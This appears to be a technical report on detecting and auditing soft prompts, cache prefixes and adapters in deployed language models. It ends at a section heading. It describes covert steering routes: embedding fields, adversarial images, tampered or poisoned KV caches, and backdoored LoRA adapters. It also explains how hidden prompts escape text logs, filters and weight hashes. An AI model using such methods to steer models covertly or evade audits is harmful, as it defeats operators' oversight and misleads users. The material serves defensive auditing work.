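# Detecting and Monitoring Soft Prompts in Deployed Language Models

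## What a soft prompt is and how it steers a frozen model

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that someone places in a language model's input to change how the model behaves. The model processes these vectors in the same way as the vectors for words, although they match no words in its vocabulary. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change, so engineers call the model frozen. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed the method at Google in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. Some papers call a soft prompt a continuous prompt. An ordinary text prompt is called a hard prompt.

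People who supervise a deployed model usually read the instructions it receives and compare its weights with an approved copy. Neither check detects a soft prompt, because a soft prompt contains no text and changes no weights.

### From text to vectors

Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model receives in place of the token. The model then does arithmetic on these vectors, and the same arithmetic works on vectors that aren't in the table. Anyone who can bypass the tokeniser and supply vectors directly can therefore give the model an input that no text would produce.

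The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The vectors the layers compute are the model's activations. At each position, the layer multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, an attention head compares that position's query with the keys at every position it can attend to, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. After the last layer, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The serving software picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

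In the usual left-to-right models, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows. Servers store them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model therefore processes a soft prompt once, at the start of a request, and later tokens use only its cached keys and values. As a result, a soft prompt slows serving very little. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) served OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with soft prompts of 256 vectors, and throughput stayed within 1.5% of the plain model's, so a deployer cannot count on noticing a slowdown.

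### Training the vectors

Prompt tuning starts from a frozen model with weights θ and a set of examples, each pairing an input X with a desired output Y. The model's embedding matrix turns X into n rows of e numbers. The trainer puts p further rows of e numbers, the soft prompt P, in front of them, and searches for the P under which the desired outputs become most probable:

maximise over P:  the sum, over all examples, of log Pr_θ( Y | [P; X] )

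In each round, the trainer runs the model on some examples, uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each number in P would affect the probability of the desired outputs, and adjusts P to make those outputs more likely. The calculation uses the model's weights θ but doesn't change them. P can start from random values or from the embeddings of ordinary words. Standard methods for training neural networks work on P because its values can vary continuously, whereas someone writing a hard prompt must choose among the rows of the embedding matrix by trial and error or discrete search.

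Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning performed worse than full retraining on the small models but matched it on the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. A five-vector prompt for that model has 20,480 parameters, and even a single vector gave strong results.

More recent prompts are longer. Zhang and colleagues use prompts of 256 vectors with GPT-OSS-20B. Each vector has 2,880 numbers, so a prompt has 256 × 2,880 = 737,280 parameters, compared with about 20 billion in the model. Stored as 32-bit numbers, a prompt takes up about three megabytes.

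Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, is a related method that adds learned content at every layer of the model rather than at the input. As *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the trainer learns extra keys and values for each layer and prepends them to the ones the model computes from the text. When a server loads these learned keys and values directly into the key-value cache, they form a cache prefix. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, which can be obtained by running the prompt through the model and saving the resulting keys and values. The limits on prefixes described in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) therefore also apply to soft prompts. The same paper points out that some prefixes correspond to no soft prompt.

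*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that works on the weights. It keeps a weight matrix W frozen, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. An operator can store the sum as the new weight matrix. The model then runs exactly as fast as before, but its weights differ from the original. For GPT-OSS-20B, a LoRA of about the same capacity as the 256-vector prompt has 814,080 parameters. "Adapter" means any small set of trained parameters attached to a frozen model, and covers all of these methods. For an auditor, the important distinction is between adapters that alter weight matrices, as LoRA does, and adapters that leave every weight unchanged.

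### What the added positions do in one attention head

Take one head and one position in the text, and consider first the model without a soft prompt. The position's query yields a score s_j with each position j that it can draw on. The head exponentiates the scores, so that each position j has a strength exp(s_j), and Z is the sum of these strengths. With v_j for the value at position j, the head's output is

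old = ( Σ exp(s_j) · v_j ) / Z

Now put prompt positions in front, with scores u_i and values w_i, and let U be the sum of their strengths exp(u_i). The head still averages everything it can draw on, so the new output is

new = ( Σ exp(s_j) · v_j + Σ exp(u_i) · w_i ) / ( Z + U )

Let λ = U / (Z + U). This is the share of the position's attention that goes to the prompt. Let r = ( Σ exp(u_i) · w_i ) / U, which is what the head would output if the prompt were all it had. The expression then reduces to

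new = (1 − λ) · old + λ · r

He et al. derived this form for prefix tuning. The output moves from its old value towards r, and how far it moves depends on how much attention the prompt receives.

For example, suppose the text has two tokens with strengths 3 and 1 and values (4, 0) and (0, 4). The head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is (3, 1). If we add one prompt vector with strength 4 and value (−2, 6), the strengths total 8, so λ = 4/8 = 0.5. The new output is half of (3, 1) plus half of (−2, 6), or (0.5, 3.5). The same vector has less effect at a position whose query matches the prompt's key less well. There the prompt may have a strength of only 1 against the same 4 for the text, so λ = 1/5 = 0.2, and an output of (3, 1) becomes (2, 2).

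The formula is exact for any head, given the head's input vectors. In the first layer, these are the plain embeddings. From the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the vectors at the text positions, so the "old" output is no longer what the unprompted model would have computed. The effects compound from layer to layer, so examining one head is not enough to determine the model's final behaviour.

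### How far a soft prompt can push a model

In the example, the prompt reduced the weights on the two text tokens from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.125, which kept their ratio at three to one. Petrov and colleagues proved that every prefix preserves such ratios. Within the layer where it acts, a prefix scales down the attention on all text tokens by the same factor and adds a bias to the output, so it can never change which text token a head weights most heavily. The bias from a single prefix vector always points in the same direction. A longer prefix can vary the direction, but only within a space that has as many dimensions as the prefix has vectors. Full retraining can change the query and key matrices and has neither restriction.

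They tested what this means for learning on transformers small enough to inspect. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of the sequences right. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order reached 85%, but a trained prefix reached 0% because the head kept attending to the smallest digits first. They then pretrained a model on a mixture of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two) without indicating in the input which task to perform. A prefix could select any of the four, with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix also reached 93% on a task absent from pretraining, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires a skill the model had never learned. A LoRA with exactly as many parameters as a 12-vector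 prefix learned this counting task to 92% accuracy while the prefix stayed at 0%, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the failure.

So a soft prompt mostly selects and combines what the model learned in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes cannot steer a model towards adversarial behaviour that is new to it. This should give deployers little reassurance, because a large model learns a great deal in pretraining, including harmful skills. Petrov and colleagues also take the success of adversarial text prompts as a sign that alignment training masks such skills without removing them. Their experiments used toy models, and it remained unclear how far the limits apply to large ones. In deeper networks, the bias from one layer does alter the attention pattern of the next, though only in a restricted way.

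Other theorems seem to point in the opposite direction. The same 2023 paper proves that, for a vocabulary of V tokens, there is a transformer in which a single learned vector can select any of the V^V possible rules for answering one token with another, while a single text token can select at most V of them. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang and Chauhan, 2023) proves that there is a sufficiently strong transformer that a prompt can steer to approximate any sequence-to-sequence function in a broad smooth class. It also proves that, for a given single layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) goes further, showing that a prefix on one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and that for sequence-to-sequence functions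 it is enough to use a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

The two kinds of result are compatible because the universality proofs show only that suitable weights exist, while a deployer's model has whatever weights its training gave it. Hsu and Lai (2026) make this criticism of the earlier proofs in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, and their own proof does not require specially chosen weights. They show that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of fairly smooth ones, given the right soft prompt. In the notation above, their construction drives λ close to 1, so the head outputs almost nothing but r. It stores samples of the function in many prompt vectors, and the query determines which samples dominate the average. A closer fit requires more prompt vectors,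 with larger magnitudes. This result does not contradict the 2023 limits, because Hsu and Lai's input is a single token, so there is no pattern of attention across a text to rearrange.

The result is also far removed from conversation, since it concerns continuous functions and tiny inputs. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) lists the approximation of discrete functions, the kind that text involves, among the unexplored questions. Experiments are a better guide to what soft prompts can do. Those of Zhang and colleagues recovered at least 90% of what reinforcement learning had added to a model in 22 of 23 settings. A deployer should assume that a soft prompt can bring out nearly anything the model is already close to being able to do.

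### Measuring the change

To put a figure on how far a prompt has moved a model, one needs a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If a model T gives the token y the probability T(y), and a model A gives it A(y), then

D(T‖A) = Σ T(y) · log( T(y) / A(y) ), summed over all tokens y

The divergence is zero when the two models make the same predictions, and it grows when A gives a low probability to tokens that have a high probability under T. D(T‖A) and D(A‖T) generally differ. In practice, the experimenter runs both models on the same text and averages the divergence over the token positions in the response.

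On its own a divergence of, say, 0.03 means little. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the share of a gap that the prompt closes. Let T be the target model, whose behaviour the prompt should reproduce, S the model without a prompt, and A the same model with the prompt. Then

G = 100 · ( 1 − D(T‖A) / D(T‖S) )

G is 0% if the prompt brings the model no closer to the target, 100% if the prompted model predicts exactly as the target does, and negative if the prompt moves the model further away. Suppose the next word in a solution can only be "But" or "So". The target gives them 50% each, the unprompted model 10% and 90%, and the prompted model 40% and 60%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence from the target is D(T‖S) = 0.511 without the prompt and D(T‖A) = 0.020 with it, so G is 96%. With a real mathematics prompt for a GPT-OSS model, the divergence fell from 0.225 to 0.030, and G was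 86.8%.

The measure has two weaknesses for an audit. First, it is an average, so it barely changes if a prompt transforms the model's answer to one request in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged. Second, it requires a target. A supplier who knows what a prompt was trained to do can calculate G, but an auditor who finds an unknown prompt has no T to compare with and can only measure how far A has moved from S.

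Using the same kind of measurement, Zhang and colleagues selectively blocked attention to the mathematics prompt and checked how much of its improvement remained. When only the response tokens could attend to the prompt, 80% remained. When only the input tokens could, 33% remained, and when neither could, about 1% did. The prompt therefore acts mostly while the model is writing its response, and less by changing how the model processes the question. When they made every response token receive the same average contribution from the prompt in one layer, the remaining share fell from 80% to 28%, so the differences in r between tokens matter. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, by contrast, attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues' newer result rests on one prompt and comes without confidence intervals, so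 it is too early to call either pattern typical.

### Incantations

A blog post of April 2026, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, calls soft prompts "incantations: words outside human vocabulary that influence model behavior". The comparison is fair because the vectors take the place of words and affect the model as words do, yet nobody can pronounce them, look them up or confidently paraphrase them, so users have to rely on what a soft prompt does. The post warns that people can train a soft prompt for any objective and drop it into any frozen model, and that a recipient who cannot inspect the vectors cannot confirm that they serve their stated purpose. The comparison misleads by hinting at hidden power, since a soft prompt works through the same weighted averages as any other input.

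### Three situations and three questions

How much an operator knows about a soft prompt depends on where it came from. Many operators will train their own. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* that over 80% of 1,200 commercial applications disclosed their hidden system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to users who asked in the right way. To counter this, they append a soft prompt to the operator's written instruction not to disclose the system prompt. The soft prompt draws the model's attention back to that instruction. They chose a soft prompt over retraining because the same model often serves other applications, which retraining could damage. An operator that trains its own soft prompt has the vectors, the training data and the objective, but it can still load an outdated version,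 attach the prompt to the wrong model or overlook a side effect.

An operator can also obtain a soft prompt from someone else, as it might install a plug-in. Zhang and colleagues foresee libraries of separately trained prompts from different parties, which operators then combine. They warn that freezing a model does not guarantee that it keeps its safety properties once a prompt, or a combination of prompts, is attached. In this case the operator has the vectors but only the supplier's description of their purpose.

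In the worst case, an intruder or an employee with access to the serving software inserts the vectors somewhere between the user's text and the model without the deployer's knowledge. The weights on disk remain the approved ones. Removing a soft prompt restores the original model exactly, so an intruder who removes it before an inspection leaves nothing in the model for inspectors to find.

An auditor must establish three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. *Presence* is whether the model is running with a soft prompt at all. *Identity* is whether that soft prompt matches, number for number, the one the deployer approved. *Effect* is what the soft prompt makes the model do, including on requests that nobody thought to try. A perfect match with the approved file establishes identity but not effect, because the file may itself carry a behaviour that its buyer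 never tested for. Odd answers are evidence of some effect, but an altered weight or an ordinary line of text could also have caused them. A soft prompt that acts only on rare requests can be present even if the model passes every behavioural test. Identity is usually the most pressing question for an operator's own prompt, and effect for a purchased one. With a hidden prompt, the auditor must first establish presence and has no approved file for comparison.

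## Where learned vectors enter a deployed model

An auditor starts by listing the places where learned vectors could enter the model. Text filters and request logs cover only the usual route, in which the tokeniser and embedding matrix turn text into vectors. The table lists the other routes. Which of them are open depends on the serving software, the operator's settings, and who can write to the server's files and memory.

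| Entry point | Who can use it | What a text log records |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding field in a request | Anyone who can call the server, once the operator has switched the field on | An empty prompt, placeholders, or text that the model never received |
| Precomputed image or audio embeddings | Anyone who can call a server that accepts them | The question, but no picture or sound |
| Ordinary image | Anyone whose picture reaches the model, including strangers on the web | The question; the picture looks normal |
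| Stored adapter file | Whoever can install files on the server or choose which ones it loads | Only the user's text |
| Cache prefix | Whoever can supply or load cache files | Only the user's text |
| Altered cache entries | Whoever can write to the cache, and in some systems an ordinary chat user | The original text, unchanged |

### Embedding fields in requests

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, accepts vectors in place of text. As vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes it, a chat request with vectors goes through these steps:

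1. The operator starts the server with the flag `--enable-prompt-embeds`. This opens the field in both of the server's interfaces: Completions, which continues a single prompt, and Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages.
2. The caller prepares a table of numbers, with one row for each input position and as many columns as the model's vectors have, and encodes it as a string of characters.
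3. The caller puts the string into a message as a separate part, before, after or between parts made of text. Any message can hold such parts, including the system message.
4. The server arranges the messages in the model's chat template, a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking. Where a message contains vectors, the server writes one placeholder token per row.
5. The server puts the caller's vectors in the placeholders' positions, and the model processes them along with the vectors for the text.

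A log that the operator takes after step 4 records where the vectors went and how many there were, but not their content. To keep the content, the operator must save the raw request, including the long encoded string.

The Completions interface does not apply the template, so the caller must supply vectors for the entire conversation, including the system prompt and the speaker markers. The operator's standing instructions are included only if the caller, or the operator's software in between, adds them.

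vLLM's developers warn that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and add: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" Their stated reason is stability, but the advice also makes sense as protection against steering. An operator who sets the flag in order to attach its own soft prompt opens the field to every caller who can reach the server, unless a gateway in front strips the field from outside requests.

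NVIDIA offers the same feature in two products that run on vLLM but handle an identical request differently. NIM is a packaged model server. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM, callers should leave the text field empty when they send vectors, and the server may report a prompt length of zero tokens. An answer to a zero-token prompt in a NIM log is therefore an easy sign to check for use of the field. Dynamo is a framework for spreading the work of serving over many machines. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, a caller may fill in both fields, and the server then ignores the text, so the log can contain text that the model never received. Dynamo reports the number of rows in the vector table as the prompt length, so a reviewer can tell that the text was not the input if, for example, it comes to four tokens and the server reports 256.

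Dynamo accepts up to ten megabytes of vectors per request. The 256-vector prompts for GPT-OSS-20B, at about three megabytes each, fit easily.

### Security flaws in the embedding field

The code that reads these vectors has also had serious flaws. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in vLLM that was present from version 0.10.2 until it was fixed in 0.11.1. The server loaded callers' vectors without checking them sufficiently. A caller could send a malicious table in sparse form, which lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions, and make the server write outside the memory set aside for the table. That could crash the server and might let the caller run code on the machine. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

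The first fix was incomplete. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explained in January that it only turned the embedding field off by default, so a server with the field on could still crash. vLLM later added a proper check, but switched it on and off for the whole process. When one chat request contained several sets of vectors, the server processed them at the same time, and an invalid table could get through while the check was off. NIST's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), published on 13 August, lists this second flaw for versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, which fixes it. The severity is 6.3, and the only listed impact is on availability. A month earlier, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) had reported that on some models a request containing only vectors shut down the entire server, and that any remote user with access to the Completions interface could send one.

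These attacks work regardless of what the vectors make the model do. CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-73557 require a malformed table, while any request made only of vectors can trigger the crash reported in July. The flaws show that anyone who can call a server with the field turned on can reach it. The code-execution flaw also matters for hidden prompts, because an intruder who can run code on the server can insert vectors after all checks on incoming requests have run. The auditor should therefore record the vLLM version as well as the flag.

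### Privacy against filtering

NVIDIA presents embeddings as "a secure alternative to traditional text prompts". A hospital, for example, could convert a patient's notes into vectors on its own machines or through a proxy, so that the inference server would receive and log only the vectors, not the words.

A server that receives vectors instead of text has no text to filter. Dynamo's front end checks the encoding and size of the vectors and skips tokenisation. In NVIDIA's design for NIM, an operator could place a filter in the proxy, where text is still available, but the proxy also accepts ready-made vectors from clients, which arrive without text.

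Sending a prompt as unmodified embeddings also does not keep it private from the server's operator. In the worked example for NIM, the vectors for a question about France's capital come straight from the model's embedding matrix. The server holds the same matrix, so its operator can look up each vector and recover the question. To prevent this, a sender would have to transform the vectors so that they no longer match the matrix, and then a filter on the server could not recover the words either.

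### The exact-row test

This look-up also gives the simplest test for presence. Let E be the embedding matrix, with V rows E_1 to E_V, and let x_i be the vector that enters the first layer at position i. If position i holds an ordinary token with number t, then

x_i = E_t

Every vector that comes from text is therefore an exact copy of one of V known rows. A vector that matches none of them did not come from a token, so it is continuous input. If all the vectors match, their row numbers are the token IDs, which the tokeniser can decode into text for an ordinary filter to check.

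Take a vocabulary of four tokens with three numbers each:

| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| the | (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) |
| refund | (0.9, 0.3, −0.4) |
| deny | (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5) |
| approve | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) |

One caller sends (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5), (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3, −0.4). All three vectors are in the table, and they decode to "deny the refund". Another caller sends the same first two vectors followed by (0.7, 0.3, −0.4). The third vector is close to "refund", but it isn't in the table, so the caller has supplied continuous input at position three. The test doesn't show what that vector does, and the nearest word, "refund", may be a poor guide to its meaning.

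On a real model, the auditor can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each row once and then look up the hash of each incoming vector, which is much faster than comparing the vector with every row. The vectors in NVIDIA's NIM example would decode to the question about France, while the ten vectors in its Dynamo example are random numbers and would match no row.

A caller cannot evade the test by using only genuine embedding rows, because the input is then a hard prompt, which can be decoded and filtered as text. The filter should still check the decoded text for speaker markers, because a caller who supplies the entire conversation can write their own system message. Servers normally guard against this for text input by controlling the template.

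A failed match shows that a soft prompt is present at that point in the input, but not which one it is or what it does. An operator's own soft prompt, such as one that protects the system prompt from disclosure, fails the test on every request. The auditor then has to compare the detected soft prompt with the approved file.

The right place to run the test is just before the first layer, after the server has merged text and vectors. Testing only incoming requests would miss vectors that the server itself adds later. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains that Amazon's version of vLLM for its own AI chips already builds a mask there, marking each position as either a token or a supplied vector. Logging this mask would show that someone used the embedding field, without any comparison of numbers. It would not distinguish a soft prompt from words that a caller had converted into vectors,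 so the operator still needs the row test. An intruder who controls the server can falsify the mask or disable the test.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

Rounding can make ordinary text fail the test. Suppose a row contains 0.3 in the sender's 32-bit copy of the model, but the server uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, which stores the same entry as 0.30078125. The two numbers do not match. Rounding the incoming vectors to the server's format before comparing them fixes this. AWS's code makes this conversion anyway when it merges the two kinds of input, so the test then checks exactly the numbers that the model will process. This is better than accepting any vector within a certain distance of a row, which would let an attacker alter vectors slightly.

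Some models multiply every row by a fixed number after the look-up. If that number is 2, "refund" enters the first layer as (1.8, 0.6, −0.8), and comparing it with the original table raises a false alarm. If the test runs after the multiplication, the auditor has to compare against scaled rows.

Privacy transforms cause failures that no adjustment of this kind can remove. The server can tell that disguised vectors are not plain rows of the embedding table, but the test can't distinguish disguised text from a soft prompt. An operator who accepts such traffic must rely on knowing who sent it or on filtering the text before it is transformed.

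### Images that act as soft prompts

Images are the most common legitimate source of vectors that match no row of the embedding table. In a vision-language model, an image encoder converts an image into vectors, which take up input positions beside those of the words. These vectors aren't expected to match word embeddings, so the row test would flag every harmless image.

An attacker can exploit this without access to the embedding field. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024), first circulated as "Soft Prompts Go Hard", Zhang, Zhang and colleagues altered the pixels of ordinary pictures so that the resulting vectors steered the model. They had a GPT-4 model write questions about each of 15 images, along with answers that had a chosen slant. They then searched for small pixel changes that made the target model give such answers, changing each colour value by at most 32 on a scale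 of 255. They trained on 40% of the questions and tested on the rest.

The altered images worked on three open models, though unevenly. On MiniGPT-4, they raised the share of answers with a positive tone from 18% to 44%, while a written instruction raised it to 61%. On LLaVA, a written instruction to answer in Spanish succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 21% for the altered image. InstructBLIP added an advertisement to 49% of its answers with the altered images and 1% with the written instruction. The team suspects that later training had suppressed some of the underlying language models' abilities and that the images restored them, which fits the view that a soft prompt mostly selects skills a model already has.

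Users have little reason to be suspicious, because they would get a sensible reply with a slant they did not ask for. A separate model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the original picture. The attacker only needs to post the picture where someone will show it to an assistant. The attacker does not need to know the exact model, because images trained on one version of MiniGPT-4 also shifted answers on other open models. The images had almost no effect on GPT-4o, where the share of positive answers was 28% for clean images and 23% for altered ones. All of these models are now old, so the experiment shows that the route exists, but not how well it works against current systems.

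Recompressing uploaded images as JPEG files is a defence that takes little computation. It cut the positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean images. The paper also lists random noise as a successful defence, but this contradicts its own results, in which 66% of answers were positive after noise was added. When the attackers put a visible patch on the image instead of spreading small changes across it, JPEG compression made almost no difference, and 52% of answers were still positive.

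Some servers let the caller send the encoder's output directly instead of a picture. This gives an attacker more freedom, because the vectors need not correspond to any image. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), which reports another crash flaw in vLLM, advises operators who want to ban these precomputed embeddings to set the number of permitted non-text inputs to zero. That setting also bans ordinary images, so using it on a vision-language model disables the model's main feature. If callers must submit the original picture, the auditor can at least run the encoder again and compare the vectors.

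### Stored adapters and cache prefixes

Soft prompts can also come from the server's own disk. Developers often train and store adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library, which supports prefix tuning among other methods. Once an operator has configured the server to attach such a file, both the users' requests and the log contain ordinary text. A row test just before the first layer detects a stored soft prompt, because its vectors occupy input positions, but it can't detect a cache prefix, which bypasses the input and leaves no vector to compare.

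Operators have a strong commercial reason to use cache prefixes, because they can save a lot of memory. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes how to replace the cache of a long document with a much smaller one trained in advance. The model first generates questions and answers about the document. Training then adjusts the small cache, with the model's weights frozen, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with the small cache and its predictions with the full document in context. The trained caches matched the quality of reading the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and they fit into existing servers, which already manage a cache for each user. PEFT has since added the method.

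The model can therefore answer from a document that appears nowhere in the logged request. In *Cartridges++* (2026), the server loads the same trained cache for many queries without access to the source text. A prefix can also hold more than facts. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) trains one to improve a frozen model's reasoning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) had one model continue from another's cache and found that conventions and dispositions moved with the cache, so reusing a cache can transfer or remove them.

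There may be no file to examine. In one experiment, *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce the equivalent of a 20-token cache prefix on the spot. An auditor of such a system has to list that second network as a separate entry point. The list should also include files that steer a model from outside the input and the cache. *SKILL2STEER* (2026) turns a written description of a skill into offsets that the serving engine adds to the activations after each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. These offsets are not a soft prompt, but they also leave the weights unchanged, and the text of the skill never enters the prompt.

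Caches may also come from other companies. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes that publishers process a document once and distribute the resulting cache as a file. The file's label gives the model, number format and length but does not describe the content, and the buyer's software must reject a file that does not fit. A buyer who has the text can audit the cache by recomputing it with the same model and deterministic software. This is not possible with a trained prefix, because it has no source text.

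### Tampering with the cache

An attacker can also change cache entries that the server computed from legitimate text. Attackers get more chances to do this as operators keep caches longer and in more places. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service on Alibaba Cloud that stores caches outside the inference server and connects to vLLM and other engines. The service can shorten the wait for the first word by up to 80%, but anyone with write access to the store could influence the model.

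The usual way of looking up a stored cache does not detect changes to its contents. vLLM reuses the cache of a shared prefix, such as a system prompt, across requests. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), it finds each block by a hash of the block's token IDs and everything before them. The hash does not cover the stored keys and values, so if these change after the server saves them, the next request with the same prefix still uses the altered block. A popular prefix can stay in the cache indefinitely, so one change may affect many users.

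Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested whether tampering with a model's cache can redirect its answer. They altered the cache of Qwen 3 models while the models explained espresso brewing, and left the visible prompt unchanged. In 64 of 324 configurations, the answer drifted to their chosen topic, the life cycle of a star. In some of the others, the text became repetitive or incoherent, which an operator would at least notice. The study used one question and one substitute topic, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about other cases.

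An attacker can tamper with a saved cache without access to the server's memory. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) studied systems that save the cache of earlier reasoning and reuse it for later questions. Using only the chat interface, an attacker could get the system to save harmless-looking text whose cache was still influenced by misleading text the system had since discarded. In a realistic retrieval system, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 46% of the time. A popular detector of malicious prompts flagged only 1% of the saved texts, because it checks the words, and the same words can have different caches depending on what came before them. To verify a saved cache, an auditor therefore needs both the saved text and everything that preceded it.

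A version of the row test might catch some of these changes. In the first layer, the keys and values at each position depend only on that position's token and its place in the sequence, so an auditor could calculate what every token in the vocabulary should produce and look for a match. Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, recovered token numbers from first-layer entries in a similar way, to hand a conversation from one model to another. With the recovered tokens, the receiving model's success at finding a specific detail in texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens rose from 9% to 99%. As a security check, the method would detect a prefix whose first-layer entries match no token, but it would miss changes made only to later layers, where the entries depend on the whole preceding text. Checking those layers requires recomputing the cache on a trusted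 copy of the model.

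## What checks on the model's weights can show

Vectors can enter a deployed model by any of these routes without changing its weights. Auditors still check the weights early, because altered weights and a hidden soft prompt can cause the same odd answers, and the weights are easier to check.

### Hashing the weight files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The deployer hashes the weight files when it approves the model and stores the hashes where the server's administrators cannot change them. The auditor later hashes the files on the server and compares the new hashes with the stored ones.

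Matching hashes prove that the weight files are identical to the approved ones, so nobody has retrained or edited the weights or merged a LoRA into them. The approved weights could still be harmful, and the server might not be running those files. An intruder could leave the approved files on disk and load others, or change the weights in memory. Some servers also keep a LoRA in a separate file and add it at run time, which leaves the base files unchanged, so the auditor has to hash every adapter file too, including any approved soft prompt.

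The model's output depends on its weights θ and its input [P; X], but the hash depends only on θ. Attaching, replacing or removing the soft prompt P leaves the hash unchanged, so a match is equally likely whether or not there is a soft prompt. An auditor who put the chance of a hidden prompt at 5% before the check should still put it at 5% afterwards. If the model has already behaved oddly, however, a match makes altered weights a less likely cause and the remaining explanations, including a soft prompt, more likely.

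A hash mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as converting the weights to another number format or splitting them into files differently. Because the hash doesn't show what changed, the auditor next subtracts the approved weights from the deployed ones. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recommends a trusted comparison copy for measuring such differences directly. Rounding leaves tiny differences across most entries, while a merged LoRA leaves the low-rank product BA. A soft prompt doesn't change the weights, so the difference is zero everywhere.

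### PEFTGuard and its collection of adapters

Hashing is less useful for an adapter from a stranger, because the buyer has no approved copy to compare it with. The main worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Several research groups have built scanners that look for backdoors in an adapter's weights without running the model or knowing the trigger.

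Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier for this purpose. They first built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. To make the backdoored ones, they planted a trigger in 5% of the training examples and paired it with an answer of their choice. On AG News, a dataset of news items to sort by topic, the backdoored model answers "World" whenever it meets the trigger. They used four attacks on this dataset:

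- RIPPLES inserts a rare string such as "cf".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure.
- StyleBkd rewrites it in a biblical style.

PEFTGuard covers LoRA and four of its variants (QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA). All five alter weight matrices. Its collection contains no soft prompts or cache prefixes.

For each layer, PEFTGuard computes the weight change BA for the query and value matrices, then stacks the results from all layers. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A small neural network classifies the adapter from these numbers. When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, it classified at least 98% of the test adapters correctly. On one dataset, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

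### What AUROC measures

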